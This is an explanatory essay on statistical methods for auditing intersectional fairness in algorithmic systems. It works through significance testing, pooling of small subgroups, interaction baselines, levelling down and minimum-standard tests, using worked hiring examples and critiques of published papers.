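In small samples, the u-value gives less protection against clearing an unfair tool than its null hypothesis implies. Suppose the eight subgroups of 50 show an observed gap of 20 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, about 19% of shuffles give a gap small enough to count, so the test doesn't clear the tool. With a tolerance of 10 points, only about 1% do, and the test rejects the hypothesis that unfairness exceeds 10 points. But a tool that treated one subgroup 15 points worse than the rest could easily have produced the same 20-point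 gap. Noise inflates both the shuffled scores and the observed score, so the observed score is unlikely to exceed the shuffled ones by much. An auditor with little data should therefore also check whether a confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance.

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, extended the u-value to models that don't involve a treatment. They tested a model that predicts which patients will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis, using 3,880 patients from All of Us, a US health research programme. These were the true positive rates for the four subgroups:

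| Subgroup | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| White women | 78% |
| Black men | 72% |
| Black women | 66% |
| White men | 45% |

The worst gap was 33 points, compared with 8 points by race alone and 17 by gender alone. But when Souligne and Subbian ran 200 shuffles with a tolerance of 0.1, the u-values were close to zero. They concluded that the disparities were consistent with chance after accounting for the model's other inputs.

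They also caution that low u-values "should not be interpreted as definitive evidence of fairness", because when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, the u-value tends towards zero whether or not the model is fair. They recommend reading u-values alongside the observed gaps.

A u-value near zero at this tolerance shows only that the real score rarely exceeded the shuffled one by more than 10 points, which is weaker than showing no difference. The shuffles also tested gaps in error rates that a statistical model had estimated from patients' other characteristics, not the 33-point gap itself. A rough calculation suggests that the observed gap is larger than luck would usually produce. If 19% of each subgroup's test patients had surgery, as in the full set of patients, the rates for white women and white men would each be based on about 45 people. A fair model would then show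 a worst gap of about 17 points on average, and a gap of 33 points only a few times in a hundred.

### Counting only what exceeds the noise

A permutation test on a summary score doesn't identify which subgroups are behind. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test each subgroup's selection rate against the rate for everyone outside it. They use a standard large-sample test if the subgroup and everyone else each have at least 30 people selected and 30 rejected. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a neutral starting assumption and simulates the range of gaps that fit the data.

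The *significant excess*, from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, turns these tests into a score. If a subgroup's confidence interval includes zero, its excess is zero. Otherwise the excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. In the hiring example, in percentage points:

| Subgroup | Gap from everyone else | 95% confidence interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
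| White men | +1.7 | −4.7 to +8.0 | 0 |
| White women | +15.7 | +9.1 to +22.4 | 9.1 |
| Black men | −11.3 | −18.9 to −3.6 | 3.6 |
| Black women | −21.1 | −30.7 to −11.6 | 11.6 |

The average excess is 6.1 points, about half of the average gap of 12.4. Zero is a sensible reference for this score because a fair system will often score at or near zero.

However, the score depends on the amount of data as well as on the system. If only ten Black women had applied and the firm had selected three, their gap would still be about 21 points, but their excess would be zero. A vendor could therefore improve its score by testing on fewer people. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the auditor tested both systems on samples of similar size.

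Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 26 subgroups of a fair system and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 74% if the tests are independent. The European audit had 2,592 subgroups, so the same 5% risk would produce about 130 false alarms on average if the system were fair.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) handles this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup and ranks them from smallest to largest. With four subgroups and a limit of 5%, the cut-offs are 1.25% for the smallest p-value, then 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. The auditor finds the largest p-value below its cut-off and flags that subgroup and every one ranked before it. In the hiring example, the p-values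 are below 0.01% for white women and Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 61% for white men. The auditor would flag every subgroup except white men, and would flag white women because they are ahead.

In a very large sample, by contrast, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore tests whether each gap exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether it differs from zero, and combines this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Someone still has to choose the tolerance. One of the paper's simulations uses 0.25, with 1,000 observations divided among 26 subgroups, or about 38 in each.

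*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models for 16 diseases, shows why readers need both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it. The largest gaps were at the intersections of attributes. Across combinations of race and insurance, the gap averaged 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. But the audit plan included significance tests only for single attributes, so we don't know how much of the 0.70 is noise. Each intersection had 8 to 14 subgroups, and the smallest contained 30 to 45 patients. The gap for food security was only 0.185, but it was statistically significant for all 16 diseases.

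### Borrowing data from similar subgroups

Partial pooling can give better estimates for small subgroups without new data. It combines each subgroup's own rate with information from the others, and relies more on the others when the subgroup is small. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = average rate + w × (subgroup's rate − average rate)

w = true variance between subgroups ÷ (true variance + sampling variance)

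In the hiring example, w for Black women is 155/(155 + 21) = 0.88, which moves their estimated selection rate only from 30% to about 32%. If only ten Black women had applied and three had been selected, the sampling variance would be 210, w would be about 0.4 and the estimate would be about 40%. The adjustment reduces noise, but it can hide a real disadvantage by making a small subgroup look more like everyone else.

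More advanced methods use the attributes that subgroups share, so an estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on data about other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to the subgroup rates, with a term for each attribute value and one for each complete subgroup. A penalty shrinks terms that the data don't support. The method returns the raw rates if there is no penalty and gives every subgroup the same rate if the penalty is very large.

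They tested this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They used records of 73,988 admissions as the ground truth and drew samples of 5,000 to see how well each method could recover it. Even in samples of that size, eight of the 32 subgroups defined by age, race and gender had fewer than ten people, and one sample included only six Hispanic women over 80.

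Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for subgroups of 25 people or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler pooling methods performed almost as well, and one of them was slightly better for the larger subgroups. An earlier Bayesian method had the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

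*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also uses data from other organisations. For instance, many firms may buy the same speech recognition program, with only a few users each in some subgroups. They can share subgroup averages and counts without sharing personal records. Across several tasks, data from even one other organisation made the estimates more accurate. This method was the only one that consistently did better than both the raw rates and a single overall rate.

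Pooling matters even more for summary scores that use ratios, where one small subgroup with an extreme rate can determine the result. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, estimated the differential fairness score, ε, from samples containing 1% of the Adult data, and compared the results with estimates from the full data:

| Method | Average error in ε |
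|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.1 |
| Raw counts with simple smoothing | 0.74 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian regression | 0.34 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.2 |

An error of 2.1 is about three times the hiring example's score of 0.69. The hierarchical model did best because it starts from the pattern across attributes but lets a subgroup depart from it when there is enough data. On a criminal justice dataset, though, plain Bayesian logistic regression did better, with an error of 0.21 against 0.39. The neural network was worse than the raw counts on both datasets, so using a model doesn't guarantee an improvement over them.

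All these methods depend on subgroups with shared attributes behaving alike. In the hiring example they do not entirely, since women do better than men among white applicants and worse among Black applicants. (The next section considers how to measure such an interaction.)

### Subgroups too small to test

Testing against chance makes disparities hardest to establish for the smallest subgroups. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a system rejects half of everyone, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine rejections before the gap is significant. They also calculated that if it rejects 90% of everyone, no subgroup with fewer than 35 members can show a significant disadvantage, even if the system rejects all of them. A fair system with that rejection rate would reject all 35 members of a subgroup about 2.5% of the time. The claim in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, where the shortfall was two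 promotions, failed for a similar reason.

One reply is that an inconclusive test does not show that a system is fair. If the firm had selected three of ten Black women, the Bayesian interval for their gap would run from about −40 to +10 points, which is compatible with severe discrimination and with none. Herlihy and colleagues likewise detected no variation in false negative rates across the diabetes subgroups, but concluded that the samples were too small to settle whether the model performed equally well for everyone. This reply is correct, but it helps small subgroups only if regulators and managers treat an inconclusive result as a reason to act rather than as a pass.

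Auditors can also collect more data. When the overall selection rate is about 50%, an auditor needs roughly 200 people in the subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and about 800 for a gap of 5 points. A large firm could reach 200 by combining several years of applications, if its selection process hadn't changed. But even a national employer might never have enough applicants with a rare combination of attributes.

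The objection is hardest to answer when the harm has already happened. The firm's records cover every applicant, so the count of rejections has no sampling error. The chance baseline instead helps evaluators judge whether the selection process would tend to produce the same gap with new applicants. That matters when deciding whether to replace the process, but it doesn't settle whether the firm treated ten particular women fairly. To judge that, someone can review the ten applications individually, without a significance test.

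## What do the separate gaps by race and by gender already predict?

An evaluator may already know that the firm in the hiring example selects Black applicants less often than white ones, and how its selection rates for women and men compare. Another possible baseline for Black women is the rate that those two gaps together would predict. If the firm selects Black women less often than that, something is affecting them that doesn't affect Black men or white women in the same way.

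Start from white men, whom the firm selects at 50%. White women do 10 points better and Black men do 10 points worse. If the two differences simply added up, they would cancel out for Black women:

predicted rate = white women + Black men − white men = 60 + 40 − 50 = 50%

The actual rate is 30%, so Black women fall 20 points short of the prediction. This shortfall is the interaction, the part of a subgroup's outcome that the separate effects of its attributes don't predict. It is also a difference of differences. Women are 10 points ahead of men among white applicants and 10 points behind them among Black applicants, and +10 and −10 are 20 points apart. (Because the calculation uses four rates, it carries the sampling error of all four, which here gives a margin of about 13 points either way.)

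The prediction changes if the evaluator has only the totals by race and by sex. The selection rate for Black applicants is 12.3 points below the population rate and the rate for women is 3.5 points above it, so the totals predict 49 − 12.3 + 3.5 = 40.2% for Black women. Their actual rate is 10 points below this prediction, compared with 20 points below the earlier one. The shortfall is half as large because the totals already include Black women's own low rate. If the firm had selected 50% of Black women, the totals would have predicted 49.8%.

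### Which group looks like the exception?

Black women look like the exception only because the calculation started from white men. The evaluator can predict any subgroup's rate by adding the rates of the two subgroups that share one attribute with it and subtracting the rate of the subgroup that shares neither:

| Subgroup | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
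| Black women | 60 + 40 − 50 = 50% | 30% | −20 |
| White men | 60 + 40 − 30 = 70% | 50% | −20 |
| White women | 50 + 30 − 40 = 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Black men | 50 + 30 − 60 = 20% | 40% | +20 |

The gap between actual and predicted results is the same 20 points in every row. An evaluator could truthfully report that Black women or white men do worse than their race and sex predict, or that white women or Black men do better.

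Epidemiologists often have a natural starting group. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) start from people with neither of the two exposures under study, such as non-smokers never exposed to asbestos. Race and sex have no such unexposed group, and starting from white men restores the undeclared norm that Crenshaw criticised. VanderWeele and Knol also mention starting from the group with the lowest risk. In the hiring example that is white women, whom the firm rejects least often. Black men then differ from the starting group in both attributes, and the main result would be that they do 20 points better than expected, although the firm selects only 40% of them.

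The sign of an interaction is poor evidence of who is disadvantaged. White men are 20 points below their predicted rate but still 20 points ahead of Black women. The safest course is to publish all four rates and to name the starting group whenever describing an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol also recommend publishing all four rates where the data allow it.

### Adding or multiplying

Now take a second invented firm, which selects 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 30% of Black men and 15% of Black women. The evaluator can combine the separate effects by adding differences, as above, or by multiplying ratios:

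additive prediction = 40 + 30 − 60 = 10%

multiplicative prediction = 40 × 30 ÷ 60 = 20%

White women's rate is two thirds of white men's 60%, and Black men's is half of it, so the multiplicative prediction for Black women is two thirds of half of 60%, or 20%. Their rate of 15% is 5 points below that and 5 points above the additive prediction of 10%. An evaluator could therefore report that Black women do better or worse than predicted from their race and sex, depending on the baseline.

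Multiplying also gives a different answer if the evaluator counts rejections instead of selections. The rejection rates are 40%, 60% and 70%, and 60 × 70 ÷ 40 predicts that the firm will reject 105% of Black women, which is impossible. The firm actually rejects 85%, so by this measure Black women do better than predicted. The additive prediction is the same whichever outcome the evaluator counts, but it can also be impossible. Selection rates of 60%, 30% and 20%, for example, would give a prediction of −10%. Many analysts instead use odds, the number selected divided by the number rejected. Odds never produce an impossible rate, and for the second firm they predict that 16% of Black women will be selected. The actual rate is 15%, so there is almost no interaction.

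VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both attributes affect the outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Readers who are told that there is "an interaction", but not on which scale, therefore learn little more than that both attributes matter.

The first firm's interaction depends less on the choice of scale. The multiplicative prediction for its Black women is 48% and the odds prediction is 50%, both far above the actual 30%. This is because women do better than men among white applicants but worse among Black applicants. VanderWeele and Knol call such a reversal a qualitative interaction. It appears on every scale, so it is worth checking for one before debating which scale to use.

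Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to add or multiply separate effects when predicting a combined one. VanderWeele and Knol use a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither asbestos exposure nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of 1.5% for people with both exposures, which is lower than the observed 4.5%, and multiplying them predicts 5.8%, which is higher.

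The case for adding is that it shows how many more people are harmed. Asbestos raises the risk by about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Comparing ratios would wrongly put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by 4.7. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson et al., 2023) quotes the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, which described a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

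Convenience is part of the case for multiplying. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) suggest that the multiplicative scale became common partly because of case-control studies, which often let researchers estimate ratios but not absolute risks. Standard software for logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, also reports interactions as ratios of odds. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in which 61% assessed interaction in some way, but only one reported it on the additive scale.

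A better argument for using ratios is that if a treatment's effect varies less across studies as a ratio than as a difference, a departure from that ratio is more noteworthy. One review of 125 meta-analyses found significant variation between studies in 47% of them using risk differences and in 35% using odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the difference may come from statistical power.

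They recommend reporting both scales, which is also good advice for fairness audits. The additive figure has a direct meaning for a hiring firm. A shortfall of 20 points among 100 Black women means the firm selected 20 fewer of them than predicted. However, an auditor who applies the four-fifths rule has already chosen ratios, and should at least check whether the interaction has the same sign on the ratio scale as on the additive one.

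### Separating the two parts across hundreds of subgroups

Two attributes with two values each produce a single interaction, but an audit with five attributes may have hundreds of subgroups. Health researchers handle these with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a comparison of two models.

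The first model treats each person's outcome as an overall average, plus a deviation for the person's subgroup, plus an individual deviation. It yields the share of all the variation between people that lies between subgroups. The second model adds a separate effect for each attribute value, such as "female" or "aged 60 or over", but no terms for combinations. A subgroup's deviation in this model is its interaction, because the separate effects have already accounted for everything that they can. The analyst then calculates how much of the variance between subgroups has gone:

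additive share = (variance between subgroups in the first model − variance in the second) ÷ variance in the first

Evans and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated blood sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 subgroups, defined by sex, race, education, income and age. Differences between subgroups accounted for 9.4% of the variation in the first model and 0.9% in the second, and the additive share was 91.4%. An ordinary regression with every possible interaction would have needed 384 coefficients, while the second model needed 13 coefficients and a variance. The method uses partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small subgroups towards the rate their attributes predict.

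For the hiring example, a rough version of the method that ignores sampling error and subgroup sizes gives a best additive fit of 55% for both white subgroups and 35% for both Black subgroups. Sex has no separate effect, because women's lead among white applicants cancels their deficit among Black applicants. Each subgroup's actual rate is 5 points from the fit, and the additive share is 80%.

The interaction for Black women has gone from 20 points to 5 because the fit spreads it over all four subgroups instead of assigning it to one. That is an advantage for anyone who doesn't want white men as the starting group. But a reader who sees "80% additive" may not realise that being a woman helps white applicants at this firm and hurts Black ones. *Understanding unequal ageing* also describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues disputed what the model can tell us about intersectional disadvantage,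 and Evans and colleagues replied that the concerns were unfounded.

The additive share would still be close to 100% if the separate effects explained 383 of the 384 subgroups perfectly and badly missed one, so Evans and colleagues advise looking at the individual deviations too.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as selection, the model combines the separate effects as logarithms of odds. At the second firm, where odds predict 16% and the actual rate is 15%, it would show almost no interaction, even though the additive and multiplicative scales each show an interaction of 5 points. Analysts can convert the results back into percentages, but the effects will still have been combined as logarithms of odds. *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism*, a British study, confusingly uses "multiplicative" for whatever remains after the additive effects.

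Readers can also misread the share of variation that lies between subgroups. *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, which examined who has a regular source of primary care, found a share of 23.2%. Age alone accounted for 48.4% of the variance between subgroups, and gender for only 5%. A small share can accompany large gaps. In a study of birthweight that Evans and colleagues describe, the share was 2.9% for single births, because babies' weights vary for many other reasons. The predicted averages for the heaviest and lightest subgroups were still 388 grams apart, a clinically meaningful difference. In the hiring example the share is about 6%, although the firm selects white women at twice the rate of Black women.

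### Do fairness metrics respond to interactions?

Most fairness metrics don't separate additive effects from interactions. Kanubala and Valera designed their five synthetic loan datasets to find out which of the two the metrics respond to. They gave sex, race and the combination of the two these strengths in the equation for the loan decision:

| Dataset | Sex | Race | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
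| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics: slift, elift, the weighted gap from Kearns and colleagues, and "demographic disparity", which is 1 minus the min-max ratio. Among the biased datasets, scores were lowest for single-axis bias and higher for intersectional, multiple and compounded bias, in that order. Because the multiple dataset scored higher than the intersectional one, they concluded that the metrics are more sensitive to additive bias than to interactions.

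The experiment doesn't establish this, because the strengths of the biases don't match. Only the single-axis and intersectional datasets can be compared fairly, since both have a strength of 2.00, and the intersectional dataset scored higher. The multiple dataset had a higher slift than the intersectional one, but its strengths add up to only 1.75 for Black women, which alone should make its slift slightly lower. Something else probably contributed. The equations also allow race and sex to affect education, income and the size of the loan, and the paper's parameter tables don't give the strength of those indirect effects. Kanubala and Valera also generated each dataset only once, so chance may have played a part.

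They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the datasets in order but hides how far apart their scores are. Raw scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 would appear as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In another test, they gradually strengthened either the additive bias or the interaction, and the metrics rose steadily in both cases. Comparing the two slopes could have shown which kind of bias affects the metrics more, but the rescaling removed that information too.

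A third problem is that the intersectional dataset doesn't fit the paper's own definition. Kanubala and Valera define intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no overall difference between women and men or between Black and white people. But they code women and Black people as 1 and men and white people as 0, so the combination equals 1 only for Black women. Any penalty on the combination therefore lowers the average for women overall and for Black people overall, which makes the dataset compounded under their definition.

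Three invented patterns with equal-sized subgroups show how much this matters:

| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction in points | Worst gap in points | Largest weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive only | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Interaction as coded | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −20 | 20 | 0.0375 |
| Interaction as defined | 45% | 55% | 55% | 45% | −20 | 10 | 0.0125 |

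In the first two patterns, Black women are 20 points behind white men. The worst gap is the same in both, but the weighted gap is larger for the interaction. In the third pattern, which meets the definition, both gaps are smaller than in the additive pattern. Which kind of bias scores higher therefore depends on how the researcher constructs the interaction. The metrics can detect an interaction that meets the definition. In the example from Ghosh and colleagues, where only Black men and white women pass, the separate gaps are zero and the worst gap is 100 points.

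Kanubala and Valera's other conclusion, that the metrics can't distinguish the two kinds of bias, is right. It follows from the formulas without the experiment, since the first two patterns have the same worst gap and the same min-max ratio. None of the formulas includes the rate that a subgroup's attributes would predict, so an auditor who wants to measure the interaction has to calculate it separately.

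### From an interaction to a cause

Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods for separating the two kinds of discrimination. In philosophy, *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (Bright and colleagues, 2016) responds to social scientists who found it hard to derive testable predictions from writing on intersectionality. It argues that some of the theory's characteristic claims are about the causal effects of belonging to several social categories at once. Researchers can express these claims as causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) and test them against data. Bright and colleagues also answer critics who doubt that belonging to a demographic category can be a cause.

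A table of selection rates can't prove or disprove a causal claim. Suppose the first firm was hiring for an office and a warehouse, and selected 60% of office applicants and 20% of warehouse applicants, whatever their race or sex. All the white women applied to the office, as did 75% of white men, 50% of Black men and 25% of Black women. The selection rates would then be 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, as in the hiring example. The whole 20-point interaction would come from who applied for which job. The application pattern could be innocent, or a recruiter could have steered Black women towards the warehouse, and the two situations would need different remedies.

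VanderWeele and Knol distinguish whether an effect differs between groups from whether the attribute that defines the groups causes the difference. Their example is a drug that works better for people with a certain hair colour. Hair colour could help doctors decide whom to treat, but if a gene linked to hair colour is the real cause, dyeing a patient's hair would not make the drug work better. To answer the causal question in an audit by race and gender, evaluators have to account for other influences connected with both attributes, which could include the job applied for, qualifications and experience. However, discrimination may have shaped all three, so adjusting for them may hide part of the harm that the audit was supposed to find.

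### Large gaps with no interaction

The strict version of this baseline can miss the complete exclusion of a group. Suppose a firm selected 60% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and no Black women. The additive prediction for Black women is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0%, which matches the actual rate, so there is no interaction. An evaluator who used only this measure would find no effect specific to Black women, although the firm rejected all of them.

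Evans and colleagues hold that the total inequality is the main point of an intersectional analysis, whether or not it is additive. They see intersectionality as a framework for choosing what to compare, so a missing interaction doesn't refute it. People at an intersection can experience discrimination in distinctive ways without an interaction appearing in a particular outcome. They warn that a subgroup with a large interaction isn't necessarily worse off in absolute terms, as white men in the hiring example illustrate.

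Kanubala and Valera care about the distinction because someone who faces bias only at the intersection may have no legal claim, as David Parris found. This is a good reason to measure interactions, but not to ignore the rest of the gap, since a Black woman whom a firm rejects because of two separate biases still doesn't get the job.

The distinction also matters when a firm chooses a remedy. In the additive pattern above (50%, 40%, 40% and 30%), raising the rate for all women by 10 points and the rate for all Black applicants by 10 points would bring every subgroup to 50%. In the pattern where only Black women are behind (50%, 50%, 50% and 30%), women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole also trail by 10 points, so separate audits by race and by sex would lead to the same remedy. That remedy would close both gaps, but it would raise white women and Black men to 60%, while Black women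 and white men would be at 50%.

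## Should the baseline be equality, a minimum standard or existing practice?

An evaluator can't tell whether a remedy has worked without some view of what the rates ought to be. The three main views are that the subgroups' rates should be equal, that every rate should be high enough, and that the disparity should be no worse than before. These are moral views, and they underlie the reference points that earlier sections treated as measurement choices. They can lead to different judgements of the same firm. The table applies all three to the hiring example and to three possible changes, with an invented minimum of 35%.

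| Outcome | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Equal rates? | All at least 35%? | Gap no wider than now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% | No | No | – |
| Everyone at 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone at the population rate | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 extra places | 55% | 75% | 45% | 35% | No | Yes | No |

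### Equality and levelling down

Equality has two advantages as a baseline. Nobody has to agree on a number, and it doesn't take past outcomes as given. Foulds and colleagues argue that a fair world would produce parity if groups have roughly the same potential and unfair conditions such as poverty and racism explain why some do worse. They allow exceptions, such as when applicants choose different university departments.

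The usual objection to equality is that a firm can reach it by making people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. If the firm selected 30% of every subgroup, it would hire 300 people instead of 490. White men, white women and Black men would lose 190 places between them, and Black women would gain none.

It also happens in practice, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces this to how developers choose models. Parity only requires the rates to match, so 0% for everyone would satisfy it. Developers therefore look for the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing the decisions that the model is least sure about, in both groups, closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. This moves some people in the disadvantaged group up and some in the advantaged group down.

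Their example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers first relabel uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. When further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, they can still narrow the gap by relabelling uncertain white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

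Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern of gains for one group and losses for the other when they ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Fairness reports typically give only the difference between the groups, so readers can't see the losses. The researchers accept unequal results as a warning sign that a system may be harming some groups, but they don't accept equality as the target for choosing a model.

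The objection applies only where the loss to one group isn't needed for the gain to another. If the firm has exactly 490 places and moves every subgroup to 49%, the 37 places that Black applicants gain must come from white applicants. Equality is therefore easier to defend as a target for scarce places than for medical diagnosis or face recognition.

### Combining equality with absolute performance

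Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, tried to build the objection into an intersectional metric. They compare two models. The first has true positive rates of 50% for its worst-off subgroup and 60% for its best-off, and the second has 65% and 95%. Differential fairness, which uses only the ratio, favours the first model, although the second is better at both ends. Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, is a weighted average of two terms, and lower scores are fairer:

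score = α × absolute term + (1 − α) × relative term

absolute term = 1 − worst-off subgroup's rate

relative term = (1 − best-off subgroup's rate) ÷ (1 − worst-off subgroup's rate)

The user chooses α between 0 and 1. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest 0.75 where errors harm some groups more than others, 0.25 where the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 otherwise.

The printed formula is mistaken because its relative term equals 1, the worst possible value, when all subgroups have the same rate. In the hiring example with α at 0.5, the score is 0.64, and raising every subgroup to 60% would worsen it to 0.70. Subtracting the ratio from 1 fixes this and reproduces the paper's result that its two example models swap ranks when α is 0.81. The hiring example then scores 0.56, and raising every subgroup to 60% improves the score to 0.20. But cutting every subgroup to 30% also improves it, to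 0.35, because the absolute term depends only on the worst-off subgroup. Levelling down therefore still improves the corrected score unless α is 1.

The paper's results tables appear to use the formula as printed, which affects how to read its main experiment. Maheshwari and colleagues trained models on four datasets and compared four fairness methods with an unconstrained model (one trained only for accuracy). The results below are for recognising smiles in photographs of faces, with subgroups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin. The last column shows the score recalculated from the average rates with the corrected formula.

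| Method | False positive rate, worst-off | False positive rate, best-off | Differential fairness (ε) | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 36% | 8% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 32% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| FairGrad | 39% | 14% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| INLP | 34% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Fair MixUp | 37% | 8% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

FairGrad, which gives groups different weights during training, made more errors than the unconstrained model for both the best-off and worst-off groups. It still scores better than that model on differential fairness, and it ranks as the fairest of the five on the corrected score. The two columns of error rates are a better guide than any of the summary scores.

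The mistake doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion that none of the methods consistently beat the unconstrained model, because the error rates support it. On a hate speech dataset, for instance, Fair MixUp raised the worst-off subgroup's true positive rate from 77% to 84%, while INLP cut it to 38%. The advantage of fairness methods also shrank as the researchers added attributes. On the face data, the best method beat the unconstrained model by 0.26 for the worst-off subgroup with one attribute and by 0.03 with four.

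The evidence of levelling down is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper counts a method as levelling down if either the best-off or the worst-off group does worse. INLP meets this definition on the face data because the best-off group's rate rose from 8% to 9%, a change no larger than the reported margin of error. INLP also lowered the worst-off group's rate, which is an improvement.

A follow-up, *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024), reports that adding artificial examples to the face data cut the false positive rate from 34% to 21% for the worst-off subgroup and from 6% to 2% for the best-off. However, balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 81% to 76%. The model probably labeled fewer people as smiling, which reduces false positives but misses more real smiles.

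These experiments suggest that the same model's score without any fairness correction is a useful reference, and using it requires no theory of justice. A developer has little reason to use a correction that doesn't improve on that score for the worst-off subgroup.

### A minimum standard

Under a minimum standard, a system is fair if it works well enough for every subgroup, even if it works better for some than for others. Himmelreich and colleagues call this view sufficiency. They argue, in part, that it gives developers better incentives. A developer can sometimes improve a system's score on parity of selection rates by making predictions known to be wrong, but making a system worse can't make it fairer under a minimum standard. The standard is also the same for every subgroup, whatever its size.

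They propose two tests of whether a subgroup's performance, m, clears a minimum, c. Both allow for sampling error with a margin of 1.64 standard errors:

margin = 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

An evaluator using the optimist's test presumes the system is fair and fails it only if m + margin is below c for at least one subgroup. An evaluator using the pessimist's test presumes the system is unfair and passes it only if m − margin is above c for every subgroup.

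Suppose a system is right for 80 of the 100 people in a subgroup, and the minimum is 75%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 points and the margin is 6.6 points, so the range runs from 73.4% to 86.6%. The system passes the optimist's test because 86.6% is above 75%, but fails the pessimist's because 73.4% is below it. At the same accuracy, the subgroup would need about 173 people for the system to pass both.

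The optimist's test is very lenient with small subgroups. A system that is right for only five people out of ten passes the 75% minimum, because the margin for a group that small is 26 points. The pessimist's test can be harsh when there are many subgroups. If a system's true accuracy were 85% for each of eight subgroups of 100 people, all eight would pass only about one time in four. Which error matters more depends on the use. The pessimist's presumption makes sense for a hospital that wants to deploy a diagnostic tool, because the hospital should have to show that the tool works for everyone.

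The simple formula also fails when the system is right for everyone or no one in a subgroup, because the margin is then zero. A subgroup with three correct results out of three would pass even the pessimist's test, although an exact calculation puts the lower limit at 37%. An evaluator should therefore use an exact interval for small subgroups.

Himmelreich and colleagues recognise that the optimist's test may discourage developers from collecting data, because more data can expose a failure. They tried both tests on 18 benchmark datasets and found that the results generally improved with more data. But they retrained the models each time, and models tend to improve with more training data. An auditor who tests a finished system on more people can't expect the same improvement.

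A minimum standard for group a is M(a) > t, where M is whatever the evaluator measures and t is the threshold. It involves no comparison between groups, but it is easy to confuse with a rule that does. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that fairness researchers sometimes measure the share of people who have enough of something, and then require that share to be equal across groups. That rule is a form of equality, and developers could satisfy it by lowering the share in every group.

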